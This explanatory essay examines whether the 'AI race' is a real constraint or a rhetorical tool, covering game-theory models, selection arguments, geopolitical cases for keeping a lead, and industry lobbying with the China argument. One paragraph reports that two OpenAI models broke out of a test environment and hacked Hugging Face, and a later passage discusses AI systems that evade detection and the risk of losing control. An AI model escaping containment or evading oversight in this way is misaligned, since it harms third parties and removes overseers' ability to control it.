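# Is the AI race a choice? Critiques of race rhetoric and the replies to them

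## What people mean by an AI race

"AI race" is the usual name for the competition among companies and among countries to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Executives and officials who describe AI development as a contest with a winner are usually arguing for speed or against restraint. Critics of race rhetoric object to this use of the phrase as an argument.

A public statement in July 2026 and a reply to it show the two sides of that dispute. On July 28, 1,134 employees of frontier firms (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints their reason, which is that each company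 and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signers. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### Three claims that travel together

Sinofsky can grant that AI firms compete and still reject the signers' reason. Race rhetoric tends to run together three claims that need separate support:

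1. A description: rivals are competing to build AI first or best.
2. A causal claim: because of that competition, no party can slow down.
3. A justification: since no party can slow down, no party is to blame for hurrying, and rules that would slow them must give way.

The shift from the description to the causal claim is easy to miss because it comes from the choice of verb. The signers wrote of pressure. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that no actor "is willing to stop unilaterally". Later, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers acknowledge that no lab "can afford" to. A firm under pressure may still hold back, and a firm that is unwilling to stop has made a decision, so only a firm that is unable to stop has no choice.

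Senator Ted Cruz gave a clear example of the justification when he announced a Senate hearing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The causal claim does not by itself support this conclusion. If no firm can slow down alone, a rule that binds all of them at once might be what they need, and the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" drew roughly that conclusion. Cruz reached the opposite one because the rival he had in mind is beyond the reach of American law.

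OpenAI's conduct that July shows that the description can be accurate even when the other two claims fail. Two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. It paused even though its rivals were still competing. Rules also held despite the competition. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both firms stayed in the competition. These interruptions were short, so they are little evidence of what a company would lose by holding back for a year. But they do refute the claim that nobody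 can slow down, and since OpenAI could stop training after the break-in, it has a weak case for saying that competition left it no choice beforehand.

### Four different contests

Much also depends on which race a speaker means.

The oldest sense is military. Scholars usually define an arms race as two states expanding their arsenals or military budgets unusually fast, each in response to the other. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) accepted that countries compete over military AI but held that this competition "does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race". The defense analyst Paul Scharre made a similar point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defense budget and that armed forces are really competing over how quickly they adopt the technology. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* objects that AI is not a weapon at all.

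States also compete for technological leadership, which combines wealth, security and prestige. In PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, Stefka Schmid and colleagues found that governments fall between the two, treating innovation as a contribution to national security and rarely using opportunities to cooperate. This kind of contest has no obvious finish line. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge classes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity and telecommunications, and it is hard to say what it would have meant to win a race for electricity.

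Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, might supply the missing finish line. Slides from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2019) describe AI as many competitions with different and changing leaders, then raise the question of whether AGI, once it seemed imminent, would leave "no room for many winners". The worry is that one competitor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. Whether anyone could gain such a lead is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the possibility seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superhuman AI, and others' view that espionage would soon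 erase any advantage.

"AI race" can also mean ordinary market competition, in which firms compete for customers, investors and researchers. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), holds that the actual race to AGI is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States. If so, American law could apply to most of the competitors, and Cruz's argument is much weaker. One kind of race can also turn into another. In the simulation games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players produced races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Races between companies alone arose especially when governments let firms act freely and ignored the risks.

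A race to the bottom on safety differs from all of these because no party is aiming for the result. Each party trims its precautions because its rivals are doing so, or because it fears they will. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so the parties that care most about being first move time and money out of safety research, and the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone. Regulation can sometimes prevent this within one country, but it is much harder to prevent between sovereign states.

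### Structure, nature and traps

A race to the bottom is an example of structural risk, which comes from the incentives and conditions around a technology rather than from one faulty system or one malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts had focused too much on accidents and misuse. Their test is to imagine one person behaving differently. If a malicious user were stopped or a careless engineer became careful, the risk of misuse or accident would shrink, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

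Zwetsloot and Dafoe's strongest example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that better engineering might have helped, but so would different incentives. Even under the existing incentives, the engineers could have left the brake on.

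To naturalize the AI race is to present the result of human decisions as a fact of nature or logic that nobody could change. One advocate of racing, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, does this explicitly: "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." A structural explanation makes the weaker claim that one party acting alone would change little. It leaves open what several parties could do together, or what a legislature could do to all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves go on to discuss regulation, legal liability and international norms, and they cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that states can manage such risks.

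The structural view is also an objection to Sinofsky's argument. Even if he is right that any of these companies could stop, one company stopping might not reduce the danger much if the danger comes from the competition as a whole.

Most of the debate's remaining vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a collective-action trap, each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes two partners in crime, caught by the police, who can each betray the other in the hope of going free or keep silent. Betrayal is each prisoner's best move whatever the other does, but both would be better off if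 both kept silent than if both betrayed. Applied to AI firms, the dilemma is that each gains by rushing whether or not its rivals do, though all would be happier if all held back. A promise to hold back is worth little unless someone enforces it, because each firm gains by breaking it.

In a stag hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is mistrust. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best by going for the stag if the other is likely to join in, and by settling for the hare if not. Neither gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, so if an AI race works this way, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough to keep both sides cooperating.

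Axios called the firms' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon used the same model in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The July statement does not settle which game the firms are in, because a company in a stag hunt would sign it sincerely and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign it, hoping that everyone else slowed down. The difference matters in practice because the first company needs reassurance that the others will slow down too, while the second needs to face a penalty if it doesn't slow down.

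Between states, the relevant idea is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to a rival, whose response leaves both less secure. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), writing that states compete to protect themselves because no authority stands above them, not out of "a desire for dominance". AI could worsen the problem because the same system may serve both attack and defense, and outsiders cannot easily tell which its owner intends. Rendall and colleagues add that an intense security dilemma could arise from the mere possibility that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could dominate the world. This could happen even if no government wanted domination, as long as each feared that another did.

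### Race talk since 2017

Race talk about AI spread quickly in 2017. That July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to build what it called a "first-mover advantage". In September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. CSET's *Mainframes* lists stories from 2017 and 2018 in Wired, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg that announced a new arms race. Critics soon responded. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) weighed the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race, and a year later CNAS (2019) warned that the perception of a race could prompt countries to deploy unsafe systems. Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense who wanted more spending on AI, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. The subject was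 still minor in AI ethics, and only about a third of the 21 sets of guidelines compared in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) mentioned military uses or an arms race.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public could watch companies race and try their products. Talk of a race between states grew at the same time. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. On July 23, 2025 the Trump administration used the metaphor in the title of its policy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which set out more than 90 federal actions. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* objected that the plan treated innovation as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and asked what the country was racing toward.

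In 2026 the debate turned to slowing down, and some of those in the race joined it. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier firm to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays against the arms-race framing, appeared later that month, with diplomats and a former Japanese foreign minister among its contributors. The OpenAI break-in and the employees' statement came in July. In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier firms to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). President Trump's position that month was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues, capitals in the original).

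## The view that competition forces firms and states to hurry

Many of those who have argued most carefully that the AI race is real want it to end. They hold that a firm or state that slows down to be careful loses ground to one that does not, so good intentions on one side change little. Race rhetoric usually assumes this without argument, but there are serious arguments for it, and the clearest uses only simple algebra.

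### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out that argument in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. They imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

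The teams also care who wins. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, its rival can still win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. That win is worth almost 0.8 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5, so the rival lowers its safety. The leader can then retake first place by cutting its own precautions slightly. The rival responds by cutting a little more, and both teams' safety keeps falling.

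They stop when undercutting no longer pays. Call the leader's safety *s* and its lead *d*. To win, the rival has to go below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI turns out safe with probability *s* and the rival values that outcome at 1 − *e*. The rival therefore undercuts only if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

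The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result without the algebra. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety settles at 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

At an enmity of 0.5, the two teams are in a collective-action trap. The race ends up worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to its rival, when it would have been worth 1 and 0.5 if both had stuck to complete safety. But a leader that returned to full precautions alone would lose to a less careful team. At an enmity of 1, a deal is even harder to reach because the rival gains nothing from the leader's victory, safe or unsafe.

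No team in the model is reckless or mistaken, so it is a good argument that competition can force careful people to hurry. But the result depends entirely on the size of the lead and the level of enmity, which are both inputs to the model. If enmity is zero, every team takes full precautions no matter how close its rivals are. Outside the model, people can change both. Export controls, security and publication decisions affect the size of a lead. Enmity depends partly on what each side expects the other to do with a victory, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A firm that says the race leaves it no choice may be right in the short term, but its own conduct helps set the conditions it will face later.

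The authors also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team's capability is public, the average gap between the best two shrinks from 0.67 to 0.33 as the field grows from two to five teams, so the winner usually has a closer rival. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

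The more surprising finding is that teams can have more reason to cut precautions when they know where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position might win anyway, and cutting precautions risks spoiling that victory, but a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut them. Frontier firms publish test scores with each new model, so their position is closest to the last row of the table. Secrecy is not necessarily the answer, because the paper notes that it can also destroy the trust an agreement would need.

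In the model, the race has one finish line and one winner, and each precaution slows a team by a fixed amount. Real markets are often less harsh, because a company in second place can make good profits and some customers will pay for a safer product. The model fits best if the first team to build AGI would gain something that nobody else could then get.

### Why good intentions might not last

The selection argument does not assume that the race has a finish line. If a technology is useful in war or business, those who adopt it grow at the expense of those who don't. After enough time, most of the survivors are adopters, whatever anyone intended. Theorists of technology call this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. It is a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology.

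The argument is most convincing over centuries and across many states, where competition can eliminate most refusals to use a powerful tool. A single company has much more room for choice over a few years, and most disputes about the AI race concern the next few years.

Research on states gives the argument some support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. On their account, this pressure makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed adoption, so competition still takes effect through political decisions. They also argue that the pressure varies with the structure of the international system, which makes it much stronger in some periods than in others.

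Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, apply the selection argument to AI. They use the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. They argue that AI meets all three because many developers build different systems, the most successful become the basis for the next generation, and rival companies imitate them. Competition then favors traits that help a system sell or win, including traits that nobody would have chosen.

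Hendrycks and colleagues think the same process acts on the companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no need to make money. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise capital and keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left to found Anthropic, which came to believe that it too had to sell products. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the safety values of people at these firms "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

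The example does not fully support that conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed under competitive pressure, but neither went out of business for being careful, and a group of dissenters built one of the leading AI companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it publicly opposed government policy on regulation and export controls, although people had warned that this would hurt it. Speaking out is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but the case shows that companies can depart from their competitors on some matters and still prosper.

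Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on older industries. Ford, under pressure from imports, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried to answer a rival aircraft from Airbus, and two crashes of the resulting plane killed 346 people. These are good examples of competition leading firms to cut corners, but it is harder to tell how much corner-cutting comes from competition overall. The same paper describes the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters as cases where competitive pressure was low.

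Hendrycks and colleagues say that rational leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, even if that could mean human extinction, when they think the alternative is a 99% chance of losing a war. In their military example, commanders believe they face these odds when deciding whether to give their weapons more autonomy.

Whether leaders should take this gamble depends on how bad defeat would be. If autonomy were certain to prevent defeat, the gamble would make sense to anyone who thought losing the war at least about a tenth as bad as extinction. Leaders who believe they are fighting for national survival may well think so, but a government that only fears falling behind in a profitable technology can't justify the gamble this way. The gamble also looks worse if the enemy takes it too. If each side runs an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at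 least one does is 19%, and neither gains an advantage.

Laws, customers and investors all shape this selection. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI system that never breaks the law competing with one that avoids getting caught. The second has the advantage if detection is unlikely or the fines are small, but competition starts to favor the law-abiding system if detection is likely and the fines are large. Intentions may matter little over time under a given set of rules, but legislators can change the rules.

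### The case for keeping a lead

The argument from geopolitics is harder to answer because countries have no shared legislature. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's effort to control superintelligent AI, made the case at length in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. According to Lawfare, he was raising millions of dollars at the time for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

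In the part titled *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition suffered 292 deaths, and Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as a lead of decades did in 1991. He thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, which James Fearon, as noted earlier, doubts.

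He expected China to become a serious competitor once its leaders understood the stakes. Chinese firms could already make chips as fine as those in Nvidia's A100, an earlier generation of AI processor. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the key algorithms.

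Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could overpower the other by secretly building some more. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be far less stable, because a state that cheated and built a few bombs would suddenly dominate everyone else. He thinks an early agreement on superintelligence would be similarly unstable. If a few months' lead is decisive, the temptation to break the agreement, and the fear that the other side will, are too strong for it to hold.

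He therefore wants the United States and its allies to be far enough ahead to slow down. With a two-year lead, they could spend an extra six months on safety at a critical moment and still finish first, which a two-month lead would not allow. Armstrong's formula similarly implies that a longer lead leaves time for more precautions.

Aschenbrenner takes it as fixed that whoever comes second loses almost everything, and that both governments will eventually act on that belief. He thinks policy can change the size of the lead, and he wants much tighter security at the labs. He also allows for cooperation, but only once the United States is clearly winning. The United States would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous technology. The weakest point in this plan is that it requires China to prefer the offer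 to a last attempt at sabotage, when Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be tremendous, at least at first.

That October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a similar "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better by accepting the offer than by competing. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy went against America's security interests.

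By January 2026 Amodei was putting the constraint more strongly, calling the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He argues that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop when there is so much to gain and no way to enforce an agreement. He adds that AI was probably inevitable once the transistor was invented, and arguably once humans learned to control fire.

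That last remark is an example of naturalizing, and it adds nothing to the argument. Even if somebody was bound to build powerful AI eventually, it doesn't follow that anyone has to build it by 2027, or with a given amount of testing. Amodei's own proposals assume that the timing can be influenced. He calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck, and he wants to deny both to China, which he says is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips. He argues that this would give democracies a buffer of a few years to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards could then govern the race between companies inside those democracies.

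Amodei takes it as given that the technology is coming and that autocracies will not agree to stop. But he treats the speed of China's progress and the rules for American companies as political decisions, and he complains that US policymakers have mostly made the wrong ones. His argument gives no reason to oppose regulation of American AI firms. His pessimism about a pause in January is also consistent with his signing "Pacing the Frontier" six months later. One of his reasons for pessimism was the lack of an enforcement mechanism, and the July statement he signed called for the government to help develop tools for controlling the pace.

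Amodei's case is less secure on why the democracies must come first. He fears that an autocracy with powerful AI could conquer other countries, and that it could make repression at home permanent. He concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI. But a government can brutalize its own citizens without threatening other countries, and only a threat to those countries would force them to hurry in self-defense. Amodei answers that nobody could be sure of resisting such a state without comparable AI. He also points out that each generation of AI can help to build the next, so a small lead may become impossible to close. If followers can catch up, though, coming second for a while is much less dangerous.

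### Two races that nobody controls

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the races are just as real and dangerous, but draws the opposite conclusion about leads. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, published on June 2, Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among around five companies and the other between the United States and China. His list of what still holds the competitors back includes the electricity supply, the number of advanced chip factories, and how much of a possible $9 trillion in spending over five years the capital markets can finance, but it doesn't include American regulation.

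Ferguson writes that Washington made "a conscious decision" not to regulate AI, and he does not blame the logic of competition for the lack of rules. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In May, President Trump postponed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading and he didn't want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version on the day Ferguson's paper appeared. The race between countries was thus Trump's reason for letting the companies race one another without rules.

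Ferguson compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a huge new market while the authorities look on. Because he takes this competition seriously, he wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also expects that less rivalry between the superpowers would reduce the pressure on the American companies.

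Ferguson's greater fear is that an American lead will frighten China into acting. Anthropic had recently developed Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave access only to selected organizations. Ferguson likens the months in which China has no equivalent to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In May, Anthropic urged the government to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson argues that Beijing may see such a lead as a reason to move first, perhaps by asserting customs control over Taiwan, where nearly all of the most advanced chips are made. His argument is largely inference about what Xi Jinping might reasonably think, and he acknowledges that he considers a crisis over Taiwan closer than most experts do.

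Even if the fear is partly mistaken, it can cause problems for the strategy of staying ahead. In Armstrong's formula, safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, and the same policy can raise both. Suppose chip controls and talk of dominance increase the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but also convince China that an American victory would be a catastrophe, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1. The level of safety the leader can maintain then falls from 0.4 to 0.3, even though its lead has grown. Offers to share the benefits, which both Aschenbrenner and Amodei make, would reduce enmity, provided the rival believed them.

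Ferguson and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree about when to negotiate. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States has nearly won. Ferguson wants talks now, because he thinks China has strong reason to want limits while it is behind and vulnerable. He notes that the Soviet Union was unwilling to discuss limits in the Cold War until it had caught up. That precedent counts against his argument as much as for it, because China might also wait until it catches up. Ferguson treats a weaker rival's fear as inevitable, but thinks nearly everything else depends on statesmen's choices.

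### Treating the pressure

People who think the competitive pressure is real argue that if the incentives exist, dismissing the race as a story told by executives will not remove them. A campaign that shames the most conscientious firm into slowing down may just send its customers to a less conscientious one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose remedies that change the incentives. They want safety rules that hold every company to a common standard, international agreements with verification and enforcement, and perhaps a joint public project to build advanced AI, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN.

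In the two-team example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the rival gains 0.3 by undercutting a fully careful leader. A penalty above 0.3 would keep both teams at complete safety. An appeal to the rival's goodwill would have to cut its enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 to have the same effect.

This is a good reply to anyone who denies that AI firms and states compete, but not to Sinofsky, whose position doesn't require denying it. It also counts against Cruz's argument that the race is a reason to avoid regulation.

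The view is right about AI only if cautious firms and states lose customers, investors or military power to less cautious rivals, and if those losses are hard to reverse. Aschenbrenner's argument against an early treaty fails if a few months' delay can be made up later. How rivals would respond if one party slowed down also matters, and that depends on facts about particular companies and the Chinese government. Even if the pressure is real, a firm can use it as an excuse only to the extent that it comes from others. A company whose own releases set the pace for everyone else has a weak claim that the pace leaves it no choice.

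## The view that race talk serves those who use it

Many of the people who warn that America could lose an AI race would profit from the policies they propose for winning it. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to his five-point plan for winning. Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022.

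Critics of race rhetoric argue that it makes a policy that a company or government agency already wanted look like a national necessity. They can accept that firms and states compete, but they object that once supporters have tied a policy to beating China, anyone who opposes it seems to be helping China.

### How a company's interest becomes the nation's

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, had a short version of the argument in his notes when he testified to the Senate in April 2018, after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. It was a reply in case anyone suggested breaking up the company: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." A press photographer captured the page, according to an analysis of the US–China race by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large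 technology companies.

The reply equates Facebook's strength with America's. A breakup would leave the same engineers and data centers in the country under several owners. The smaller companies might compete better or worse against Chinese firms, but Zuckerberg's notes give no reason to expect either.

AI Now gathered public statements, lobbying papers, official reports and bills, and found the race argument in disputes over antitrust law, privacy law and public funding for AI. In 2021 Congress was considering four bills to curb the largest technology companies, none of which became law. A lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling the bills a threat to national security. The group argued, among other things, that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Former senior defense officials then made similar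 points in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to Big Tech.

The officials' letter carried weight because they seemed to be independent experts on security. Lawmakers would have read it differently if they had known about the ties, though the officials may have been sincere.

Government agencies can use the argument too. *When the chips are down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces its use by companies and officials, and Liu presents much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's request for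 AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Liu compares what people said about China with the contracts, donations and government jobs that they or their associates received. This is good evidence that their argument coincided with their interests, but much weaker evidence that the argument produced the contracts, since the Pentagon had other reasons to buy more AI after 2021, including how much better AI had become.

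Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, focuses on deregulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold it think each month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could. Abiri sums up their position as "win first, tidy up later". Using speeches, hearings and company documents, he argues that this belief turns policy questions with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival.

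Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. In 2023 its regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept strict content rules and mandatory security assessments. He concedes that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because the government does not debate its rules in public.

### What the argument has won

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In practice, invoking China has not always worked.

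According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman asked for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI in 2017, telling American intelligence officials that the company had to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI later raised billions from private investors instead, including $13 billion from Microsoft. Of all the cases, this one reflects worst on the speaker, because Altman made a specific factual claim to people whose job was to know whether it was true.

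Zuckerberg also told the Senate in 2018 that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He appeared to be more successful, as Congress did not pass a general privacy law. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a new federal privacy bill, which also failed. But the bill had other problems, including a dispute over whether it should override stronger state laws.

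California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated objection was unrelated to China. He said the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

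In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its comments on the planned AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI, fewer copyright restrictions on training data and relief from state AI laws. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of regulation. In the plan it published in July, the administration sped up infrastructure projects, discouraged state regulation and told agencies to buy more AI, but did not address copyright. OpenAI got most of what it asked for, though the administration already agreed with much of it.

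The argument failed most clearly that same summer, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives had passed the ban in May 2025, and supporters had warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race that year, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In December Trump issued an executive order against differing state rules, The Oxford Blue reports, but such an order cannot repeal a state law.

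The China argument is easiest to connect to a decision in the case of the AI executive order that Trump postponed in May 2026. The draft would have set up a voluntary 90-day testing system for frontier models, according to Ground News' *Trump postpones signing artificial intelligence order*. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called him on the day of the planned signing to object. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk made similar calls, although PYMNTS notes that Musk publicly disputed pressing for the delay. OpenAI supported the order, a source told Semafor, so the industry was not united against it.

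Twelve days after the planned signing, Trump approved an order that gave the government up to 30 days to examine a model but no authority to block its release. The opponents had won a short delay and a review period a third as long as first proposed. Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for the delay, which is stronger evidence of the race argument's influence than the other cases offer. Still, Semafor's sources attribute the lobbyists' success to allies inside the White House who already favored rapid development.

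In September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The same day, he and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews. Zuckerberg had pitched the idea at a state dinner and then drafted the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He had reportedly lobbied against a government review in May, four months before he wrote the industry's own version.

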